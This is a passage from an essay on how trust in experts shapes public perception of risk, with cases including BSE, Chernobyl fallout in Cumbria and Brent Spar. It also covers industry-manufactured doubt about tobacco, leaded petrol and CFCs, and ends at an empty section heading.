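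Kahan would not regard sound reasoning as a rival explanation. In *The cultural certification of truth in the Liberal Republic of Science*, a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, he argues that cultural cognition is part of human rationality, not a bias. Almost nobody can check the evidence on nuclear waste for themselves, so people have to decide whom to believe, and those who share their values are a natural place to start. This brings Kahan closer to the critics. It also means that people's reactions to a warning depend heavily on who gives it and whether they have reason to trust that source.

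## How trust in experts, industry and regulators shapes judgement

People who cannot test a reactor, a pesticide or a beefburger themselves look for signs of who is reliable. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* points out that trust matters most when the people exposed to a danger have no control over it. A motorcyclist can slow down, but someone who lives beside a chemical works depends on the company to run it properly and on inspectors to notice if it doesn't.

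### What makes a source believable

Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, summarise fifty years of research by saying that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. Family doctors usually seem to have all three qualities. A nuclear company's chief engineer may know far more about reactors than any critic, but people living nearby may still see the engineer as an outsider with a commercial interest.

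Similarity here mostly means shared values. In the experiment on the HPV vaccine, for instance, the gap between cultural groups nearly closed when experts argued against the side their values suggested. The same seems to happen with whole academic fields. People tend to see sociologists as left-wing and economists as right-wing, and *A four-level model of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2025) cites research linking these impressions to how much people trust each field. Shared values are a fair guide to whether an expert wants what you want, but not to whether the expert is right.

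Research on a referendum in Storuman, a Swedish district considering a nuclear waste store, found that people can also trust the experts and still reject the technology. Lennart Sjöberg, the critic of cultural theory, explained this by saying that people may think the engineers are honest and able but doubt that science has discovered all the dangers. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of genetically modified food in China, cites follow-up work in which this doubt about the science was more closely related to perceived risk than trust in the people in charge was.

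### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine living near a nuclear power station and rate how much each of 45 news items would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The students said bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, would lower their trust much more than good news, such as a year without any problems, would raise it. The only good news that many students said would raise their trust a lot was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant.

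In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event, while safe operation draws little notice. People find bad news more believable than good news. Those who distrust a company also avoid it, so they don't see evidence that might change their minds. Slovic blamed conflict over risk on an open political system that keeps exposing failures, not on public ignorance.

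It can also be sensible to react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Suppose that 95 per cent of a careful operator's years are trouble-free, compared with 80 per cent of a careless one's. A cover-up comes to light in 1 per cent of years at a careful plant and 10 per cent at a careless one. A neighbour who thinks the operator equally likely to be careful or careless should be 54 per cent confident that it is careful after one trouble-free year, but only 9 per cent confident after a cover-up. It would then take fourteen trouble-free years to bring the neighbour's confidence back above 50 per cent.

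Not everyone reacts like this. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, ran a similar exercise in Britain using news about genetically modified food. People with firm opinions interpreted the news to fit those opinions, and bad news carried more weight mainly with people in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's responses depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. An industry's firmest supporters may therefore keep trusting it after a scandal that makes other people lose confidence.

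### Does trust matter most when people know little?

If people rely on trust in the source when they cannot judge a danger themselves, trust should matter less for dangers they understand. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the authorities. For hazards that participants knew little about, those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit. For familiar hazards, trust was not significantly linked to perceived risk or benefit.

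For two decades, a standard finding was that trust in the authorities is more strongly linked to perceived risk when people know little about a hazard. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, did not replicate this. It put the same questions about 33 hazards to 1,070 people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew more about a hazard (−0.18) than among those who felt they knew less (−0.15), on a scale where 0 means no link.

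That difference is too small to support a new theory. It is safer to conclude that trust has a modest connection with perceived risk, however much people think they know. Neither study measured what they actually know. The original result may have been a fluke of a small sample. Pauer and colleagues also suggest that the internet may have changed how people use trust. In an unplanned analysis, they found that trust mattered more to people who felt they lacked control over a hazard, but this difference was also tiny.

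Confidence in the authorities varied far more from one hazard to another. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 5.3 for firefighting, 3.9 for nuclear power and 2.8 for social media.

### Does trust come first?

All this assumes that trusting a regulator makes people see less danger, but the effect could run the other way. Someone who dislikes the idea of modified food may decide that anyone who approves it is untrustworthy.

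Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of British survey data to compare two explanations of the link between trust in regulators and acceptance of genetically modified (GM) food. In the first, trust shapes people's beliefs about risks and benefits, and those beliefs determine whether they accept the food. In the second, people's general like or dislike of GM food shapes all their answers, including whether they trust the regulator. The data fitted the second explanation better. General feeling accounted for much of the correlation between people's answers, and trust seemed to express their acceptance of GM food rather than cause it.

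This would make it harder for regulators to win over opponents by becoming more trustworthy. But most research on the subject relies on surveys taken at a single moment, which are poor evidence of causation, as Siegrist (2021) notes in *Trust and Risk Perception*. A study cited by Pauer and colleagues provides better evidence. It measured trust five months before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and found that this trust predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. The earlier trust cannot have been a reaction to the accident, although it may have reflected an existing liking for nuclear power.

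Trust and people's feelings about a technology probably influence each other. Existing feelings may matter more in old disputes such as nuclear power, and trust may matter more when a technology is new and few people have an opinion of it, though the evidence for this is weak.

### Scientists who make products and scientists who detect harm

Political outlook also affects which scientists people trust. The American sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap distinguish "production" science, which creates new technologies and goods to sell, from "impact" science, which looks for the damage they do to health and the environment. A chemist who develops a weedkiller does production science, and a toxicologist who checks whether it causes cancer does impact science. Most technology warnings come from impact science.

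A study of 798 people, reported by McCright and colleagues in 2013, found that conservatives trusted food scientists, industrial chemists and petroleum geologists more than specialists in public health and the environment, according to the University of Florida's *Why Do Science Issues Seem to Divide us Along Party Lines*. *Clarifying anti-reflexivity* (Dunlap, 2014) adds that conservatives trusted scientists who detect harm significantly less than liberals did, and scientists who develop products slightly more. Dunlap and McCright had predicted this. They argue that conservatives resist evidence of environmental harm in order to defend the economic system that causes it. The historians of science Oreskes and Conway (2022) similarly trace climate denial to hostility towards government regulation.

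Dunlap concedes that the effects were modest and calls for more representative samples. Rekker has since run a larger test with 5,306 people in ten European countries. Right-wing people did trust environmental science less. Left-wing and right-wing people trusted agricultural science about equally, but left-wing people trusted science as a whole more, so their trust in agricultural science was lower than their general trust in science would predict. Rekker counts this as strong support for the theory. However, this gap is much milder than hostility and doesn't show that left-wing voters reject agricultural science.

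Rekker also found that Europeans put little trust in the claim that modified crops pose no health risk, despite the scientific consensus. Trust in parliaments, courts and other public institutions predicted their answers slightly better than trust in agricultural science did (0.12 against 0.08). For human-caused climate change, trust in environmental science predicted answers far better than trust in institutions did (0.30 against 0.06). Some of the doubt about modified food may therefore come from distrust of governments.

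*Trust in Scientists on Climate Change and Vaccines* reports that liberals trust scientists more than conservatives do on both subjects, and takes this as a sign of a broader divide over science. The vaccine result doesn't fit the theory easily, because vaccines are products of a profitable industry and conservatives should therefore trust the scientists behind them. A defender of the theory could answer that public health agencies promote vaccines and governments sometimes require them, which makes vaccines look like regulation.

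### Who pays the scientist

Comparing scientists who work on products with scientists who detect harm doesn't separate the effect of what they study from the effect of who employs them. Petroleum geologists often work for oil companies, while public health researchers mostly work for universities and governments. To measure how much the employer matters, researchers have to vary only the source of the money.

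In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial, even a well-designed one, and were less willing to prescribe the drug when the summary said a pharmaceutical company had paid for the trial.

Suspicion of company-funded research had some basis. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drugs and medical devices and found that company-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies' methods were no worse by the usual checks, but a company can still skew the evidence, for example by comparing its drug with a weak rival or by not publishing trials with disappointing results.

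University scientists also have interests, including grants, patents and reputations, and many take money from industry. Knowing more science does not seem to stop people suspecting that such interests affect research. In a Pew Research Center survey about genetically modified food, described by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, people with more scientific knowledge were more likely to trust scientists to give full and accurate information. But people with little knowledge were slightly less likely to say that a wish to help industry influenced the findings.

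### How far people trust scientists now

There has been no general collapse of trust in scientists. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall.

People had more confidence in scientists' ability than in their character. Some 78 per cent thought scientists qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most of them honest and 56 per cent thought most of them concerned about people's well-being. Just 42 per cent believed scientists pay attention to what others think. Small differences between countries mean little, because people may have understood the questions slightly differently in different languages.

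In most of the countries they studied, Cologna and colleagues found no clear link between political leaning and trust in scientists. Right-leaning people trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries, but more in parts of Eastern Europe, South-East Asia and Africa. They suggest that trust may depend more on what party leaders say about scientists than on ideology.

The United States is one of the countries where confidence in science divides along political lines. *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)* cites the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, in which 49 per cent of conservatives and 48 per cent of liberals had "a great deal" of confidence in the people running the scientific community in 1974. By 2010 the figures were 38 and 50 per cent. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan objected that this trend rests on one answer to one question.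 Someone who moves from "a great deal" to "only some" confidence has not necessarily become distrustful.

More recent polls still show a wide partisan gap. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Republicans 22 percentage points behind Democrats in having at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. In a Pew survey of October 2024, 88 per cent of Democrats and a majority of Republicans, 66 per cent, had that much confidence.

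The reason for the decline is disputed. The rejoinder that quotes the 1974 and 2010 figures suggests that scientific organisations drove conservatives away by promoting liberal causes. *Trends in American scientists’ political donations and implications for trust in science* replies that there is no solid evidence that scientists distort their research for liberal ends. It reports that the share of conservative Republicans who see scientists as liberal rose from 28 per cent in 2009 to 42 per cent in 2014. If people trust those who share their values, seeing scientists as liberal could reduce conservatives’ trust in them even when their research is sound.

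### British beef

In 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which destroys the brains of cattle. Cattle were catching it from feed made partly from the remains of other cattle, and the government banned such feed in 1988. It also asked a committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether the disease endangered people.

The committee reported in February 1989 that this was most unlikely. Its main reason was that people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for about two centuries without apparent harm. It added that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Officials often quoted the conclusion without the caveat.

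Later that year the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food. This was a sensible precaution, but slaughterhouses did not always remove all the banned material.

In May 1990 vets found a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might cross between species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The government's Chief Medical Officer said that everyone could eat beef safely. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds University, wanted infected herds slaughtered, and a committee of MPs accused him of drawing sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence.

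On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the more than 100,000 in the worst forecasts.

A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the British government had not lied about the risk to people from BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, and they played it down because they feared the public would overreact. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when it learned the truth.

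People were right to distrust the assurances, although those who suspected a deliberate lie were wrong about the reason. Sjöberg's kind of doubt fits the case best, because the experts were honest but knew too little about a new disease to be so reassuring. People also had good reason to be wary of the agriculture ministry, which had to promote farming as well as protect consumers. In 2000 Britain moved responsibility for food safety to a separate Food Standards Agency.

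Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes a wider shift in Britain from deferring to official judgements towards doubting them. Many commentators think BSE hastened this shift and helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, which reached their shops about the same time.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A week after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Officials first said there was nothing to worry about. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, expecting the ban to last only about three weeks. In July they extended it indefinitely. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

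The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants take up little of it. The Cumbrian hills are largely acid peat, where grass keeps taking up caesium, so the sheep went on eating contaminated grass year after year.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they had noticed other mistakes. Advisers told them to keep their lambs in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated. The farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later in the year. One expert suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no sheep would look at.

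Scientists also tested whether spreading a clay mineral called bentonite on the ground would bind the caesium, and penned sheep on separate plots to compare the results. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would do badly in pens, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging the farmers' warning.

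The farmers could not measure caesium, but they could judge what the experts said about sheep, grass and weather. On those subjects the experts were often wrong and seldom admitted doubt. Wynne argued that this, rather than ignorance of radiation, led the farmers to distrust them. His interviews explain why distrust was reasonable in the one farming district he studied, but they can't show how common this reaction is.

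The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mix of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl. The farmers were partly right. According to Wynne, the scientists later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from the 1957 fire and old weapons tests.

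### When distrust misleads

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused floating oil store, in the deep Atlantic. The environmental group Greenpeace occupied it and said it still held about 5,500 tonnes of oil, far more than Shell had declared. Motorists in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell, which gave up the plan in June.

Greenpeace had taken its samples from the wrong place, and it apologised to Shell in September. People who believed Greenpeace's figure for the amount of oil over Shell's had followed a sensible rule, since Shell stood to save money by dumping the structure and Greenpeace did not, but in this case they were wrong. Greenpeace's wider objection to dumping at sea did not depend on the amount of oil, and in 1998 European governments agreed to ban the dumping of most disused offshore installations.

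The Brent Spar dispute was easier to settle than the one over beef because inspectors could measure the oil. Shell hired the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas to inspect the structure, and the firm's estimate of the oil was close to Shell's own. Nobody could have checked the safety of beef as quickly, because the human disease takes years to appear.

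## How companies cast doubt on warnings about their products

Shell benefited from having the Brent Spar inspected because its estimate of the oil inside was about right, but a company whose product does harm benefits from keeping people unsure about the harm. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is. The company usually only has to make officials and customers think that scientists still disagree, not that the product is safe, because governments are slow to ban a profitable product while its dangers seem uncertain.

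### How manufactured doubt works

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical pipe lining privately learns that it probably damages kidneys. The firm can dispute the causal link by pointing out that diabetes damages kidneys too. It can oppose any restrictions until someone proves that the lining harms people, which could take twenty years. It can fund research by scientists who already doubt the danger, or claim that the compound has no effect below a certain dose and that the public receives less than this. It can also call the chemist hysterical and warn that a ban would close the factory and eliminate 2,000 jobs.

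A company could make any of these arguments honestly, since diabetes does damage kidneys, many substances have a safe threshold, and factories do close. The arguments become manufactured doubt when a company uses them to hide what it has good reason to believe, and outsiders can rarely prove that without seeing its internal documents.

The tobacco industry's campaign is the best documented because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. The next month they published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for research. Much of the research they funded was respectable, but it dealt more with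 the general biology of cancer than with smoking. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

### Leaded petrol and the deaths of 1924

Petrol companies added lead to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel explodes too early in the cylinder and wastes power. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that about one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead prevented it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the additive and named it Ethyl, a name that avoided the word "lead". The chemical company du Pont, which owned a third of General Motors, was the additive's largest manufacturer, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

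In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became violently insane. Five died and dozens went to hospital. Staff had nicknamed the place the "looney gas building", according to Gulf Times' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas century after first*. A manager suggested that the men had gone mad from overwork. Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, breathed its vapour for a minute and said he could do this every day without harm, although he had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning.

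The deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill, but it was harder to tell whether the small amount of lead in car exhaust would harm the public. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought it would. Henderson estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to EHN, an environmental news service. Midgley joked about the danger and falsely insisted there was no other way to raise an engine's power. He had tested alcohol and knew it worked, but stopping engine knock took far more alcohol than lead, and nobody could patent alcohol.

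The first official study of the exhaust, by the US Bureau of Mines, found no danger. General Motors had paid for it, and the bureau had agreed to let the companies approve its reports before publication. Henderson wanted an independent inquiry. He wrote to the Surgeon General, who headed the US Public Health Service, that a February 1925 decision by New York's Public Health Council "virtually authorizes" public sales (Henderson, 1925). He urged the Surgeon General to appoint a commission as soon as possible. By May, The World, a New York newspaper, was reporting critics' allegations that the original tests were inadequate and open to influence.

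Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales shortly beforehand. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive a "gift of God" that would make the world's oil last longer. Hamilton replied that inspectors might control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

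After one day of discussion, a committee of experts took up the matter and examined 252 drivers, garage hands and other workers in Ohio. It reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, and Ethyl went back on sale. The committee also warned that longer use might reveal diseases that develop more slowly, and asked the government to keep studying the question, but the government didn't do so.

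A study of this size could not have settled the matter. If leaded petrol had seriously poisoned one exposed person in a thousand, the chance of finding no cases among 252 people would have been

0.999²⁵² ≈ 0.78

or 78 per cent, even if all of them had been exposed. Nor could a few months of examinations detect an illness that took decades to develop.

### Robert Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised Ethyl, told the 1925 conference that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he said, mere opinions were no reason to give up something so useful. This left the job of proving harm to people with little money for research. Kehoe, by contrast, ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati paid for by Ethyl, General Motors and du Pont. For about forty years, the laboratory dominated American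 research on the health effects of leaded petrol.

Kehoe argued that everyone has some lead in the body because soil and food contain it, and that the body normally excretes as much as it takes in. He put the threshold for poisoning at about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood, well above the level in most Americans. In the 1930s he found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, which seemed to confirm that it was natural, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery.

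Kehoe may have believed all this. He published his measurements, and his safety rules protected the workers who handled the additive. But he was wrong to look for harm mainly in people with obvious symptoms and to treat a common level of lead as natural. In 1959 the Public Health Service let Ethyl put more lead in petrol, but it regretted that nobody had done the studies the committee had asked for in 1926.

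### Clair Patterson's measurements

The strongest challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. In the 1950s he had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring forms of lead in meteorites. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. He then found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than deep down, which suggested that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he calculated that the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

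Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and recommended publication, although he called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology. Patterson soon lost research money from the oil industry and a contract with the Public Health Service. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that the lead in Greenland's snow had increased more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not that it made them ill. Better evidence of harm came in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. None of the children had symptoms of poisoning, but those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least. Two psychologists whom companies had hired as experts in a lead pollution case later accused Needleman of misconduct,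 but a university hearing cleared him.

### The end of leaded petrol

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl sued, arguing that the agency had acted without proof of harm. In 1976 an appeals court narrowly ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk, rejecting Kehoe's rule.

As the amount of lead used in petrol fell between 1976 and 1980, the average amount in Americans' blood fell closely with it, by 37 per cent. That would be very hard to explain if most of the lead in their blood were natural. Health officials also kept lowering the blood lead level they considered a concern in children, from 40 micrograms per decilitre in 1970 to 10 in 1991 and 3.5 in 2021, and they no longer recognise any level as safe.

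The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, but many poorer countries kept using it. At the start of this century it was still on sale in 117 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline* reports that Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said people who worked with the agency to end the trade had received threats. Algerian service stations, the last in the world to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, according to UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a ‘milestone for multilateralism’*. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

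UNEP estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and will save the world economy $2.45 trillion. These figures come from models and are much less certain than the fall in blood lead levels. UNEP also credits the change with reducing crime, but that claim is more disputed.

Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQ of people living in the United States in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total, although some of that lead came from paint and pipes. Henderson had been right that the harm would be too gradual for people to see, since nobody would notice a loss of 2.6 points in one person. But if everyone in a population with an average IQ of 100 lost that much, the share scoring below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent.

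### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in the late 1920s. These gases are not flammable or poisonous, and by the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after people release them. The gases react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above the ground. Ultraviolet light there breaks off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of that light:

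Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Molina and Rowland based this prediction on laboratory chemistry and calculation. Nobody had yet observed any damage to the ozone layer.

Manufacturers of CFCs responded to the theory that these chemicals damage the ozone layer much as Ethyl had responded to warnings about leaded petrol. Du Pont, the largest of them, called for more evidence and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, which was almost the same promise that Kehoe had made in 1925. The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British atmospheric scientist who dismissed the theory as a scare story. Companies also warned of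 lost jobs.

Some of the uncertainty was real, and the manufacturers paid for serious atmospheric research as well as publicity. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements. Someone who followed only these figures could reasonably have thought in 1984 that the danger was shrinking.

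Many Americans gave up spray cans anyway, and the government banned CFCs in most of them from 1978. Efforts to reduce CFC use then stalled. Du Pont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, while other uses of CFCs kept growing.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would deplete the ozone layer, but they had not predicted a hole over Antarctica, where chemical reactions on icy clouds greatly speed up the destruction.

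On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Weeks later, scientists announced aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. In early March 1988, du Pont's chairman still refused to stop producing CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would phase them out. Later agreements turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

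### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

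The weather changes the size of the ozone hole so much that one year shows little about the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to NOAA (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica trapped cold air. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chemical as it did in 2000. NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

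The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products (Reimann, 2026). Regulators had assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of this material escapes. According to MIT's account of the research, the true figure is nearer 3.6 per cent, and if that continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

### Why governments acted sooner on CFCs than on lead

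The United States restricted CFCs four years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and countries agreed on a treaty to limit them after thirteen years. The United States limited lead in petrol 49 years after the refinery deaths, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol after 97 years.

The most convincing explanation is that giving up CFCs cost their makers less than giving up lead would have cost Ethyl. Cheap substitutes already existed for spray cans. Du Pont could expect to sell new refrigerants in place of the old ones, and a treaty would bind its competitors too. Replacing lead with alcohol, by contrast, would have destroyed Ethyl's business. The later history of lead fits this explanation. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. By 1970 it wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters it planned to use to meet new pollution limits. American use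 of lead in petrol began to fall soon afterwards.

Companies also had less control over the science of CFCs. Government agencies and universities in several countries were studying the stratosphere, and no company laboratory dominated the research as Kehoe's had dominated research on lead. The law had also changed. Cumming could only give advice in 1925, but in 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate anything the agency could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer.

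Public opinion probably helped too. Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on the pesticide DDT had already made many Americans wary of chemicals. Skin cancer and a hole in the ozone layer are also easier to picture than a small loss of intelligence. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

### Did the doubters act from conviction or for money?

Companies have an obvious reason to defend their products, but some eminent scientists with secure careers have also disputed strong evidence of harm. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) traces the role of a small group of physicists in American disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. The main figures were Fred Singer, William Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow and Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. They had made their names in Cold War science and usually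 had no special training in the subjects they disputed.

Oreskes and Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* that these men acted mainly from a belief in free markets. They had spent years opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards it. The book gives corporate money a smaller role than Buchanan's review suggests when it calls the men "mercenaries hired by corporations". In their reply to four historians in Hamblin's *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011), Oreskes and Conway point out that Nierenberg played down global warming in an official report in 1983, before the earliest coordinated corporate campaign against carbon regulation that they could find, which began in 1989.

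Some of the people who cast doubt on warnings received money from companies. Seitz, for example, received large sums for research from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. But a person can take money to defend something they already believe, so payment alone doesn't show why they believe it.

Critics have questioned the evidence about motive. Neil Maher, one of the historians in the roundtable, accepts that the physicists spread doubt and delayed regulation but finds too little proof that they did it out of devotion to free markets. Ronald Doel, also in the roundtable, thinks the book oversimplifies its subjects. It says Laurence Kulp, who wrote an official report playing down acid rain, was known for conservative religious views and that colleagues called him a "theochemist". According to Doel, the nickname was about thirty years out of date by then, and Kulp had long since come to defend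 evolution against literal readings of the Bible. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors argued that the views in the 1983 climate report were in line with those of the other scientists who wrote it.

Mark Carey objects that Oreskes and Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt* describes the political and financial pressures on the doubters but contains little about the pressures on other scientists. Oreskes and Conway reply that peer review is fallible but still the best guide to what scientists know, and that it supported the environmentalists' reading of the evidence in every case they studied.

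The argument about free markets is plausible, and it fits the experiments in which people doubted a problem because they disliked the remedy. Its main weakness is that Oreskes and Conway chose scientists who rejected the evidence. To show that free-market beliefs made the difference, they would also need to study people who held those beliefs but accepted the evidence, as some politicians did. Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist and a firm believer in free markets, campaigned to protect the ozone layer, and Ronald Reagan's government signed the Montreal Protocol.

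The physicists also questioned motives. In 1989 Singer suggested that scientists who opposed ozone-destroying chemicals wanted prestige, research grants and the feeling that they were saving the world. Spencer Weart, another historian in the roundtable, thinks this was the first time scientists had systematically made such charges against a whole field of research. The measurements of chlorine over Antarctica are stronger evidence against Singer's position than his own motives or politics.

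### Does funding predict conclusions?

When a product's survival is at stake, funding can predict conclusions far better than it did in Lundh's review of drug trials. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Ninety-four per cent of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

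In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes compared animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. More than 90 per cent of the government-funded studies reported effects, but none of the 11 industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A imitates, so even a careful and honest experiment on these rats had little chance of finding harm.

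These comparisons do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies can choose scientists who already agree with them. They also don't show which side is right. Government-funded laboratories may be more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, and regulators still disagree about the danger of bisphenol A. For someone judging a product, though, it hardly matters whether a company bought a conclusion or chose scientists who already held it, because either way the number of reassuring studies partly reflects how much the company spent.

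### Campaigners, lawyers and companies that were right

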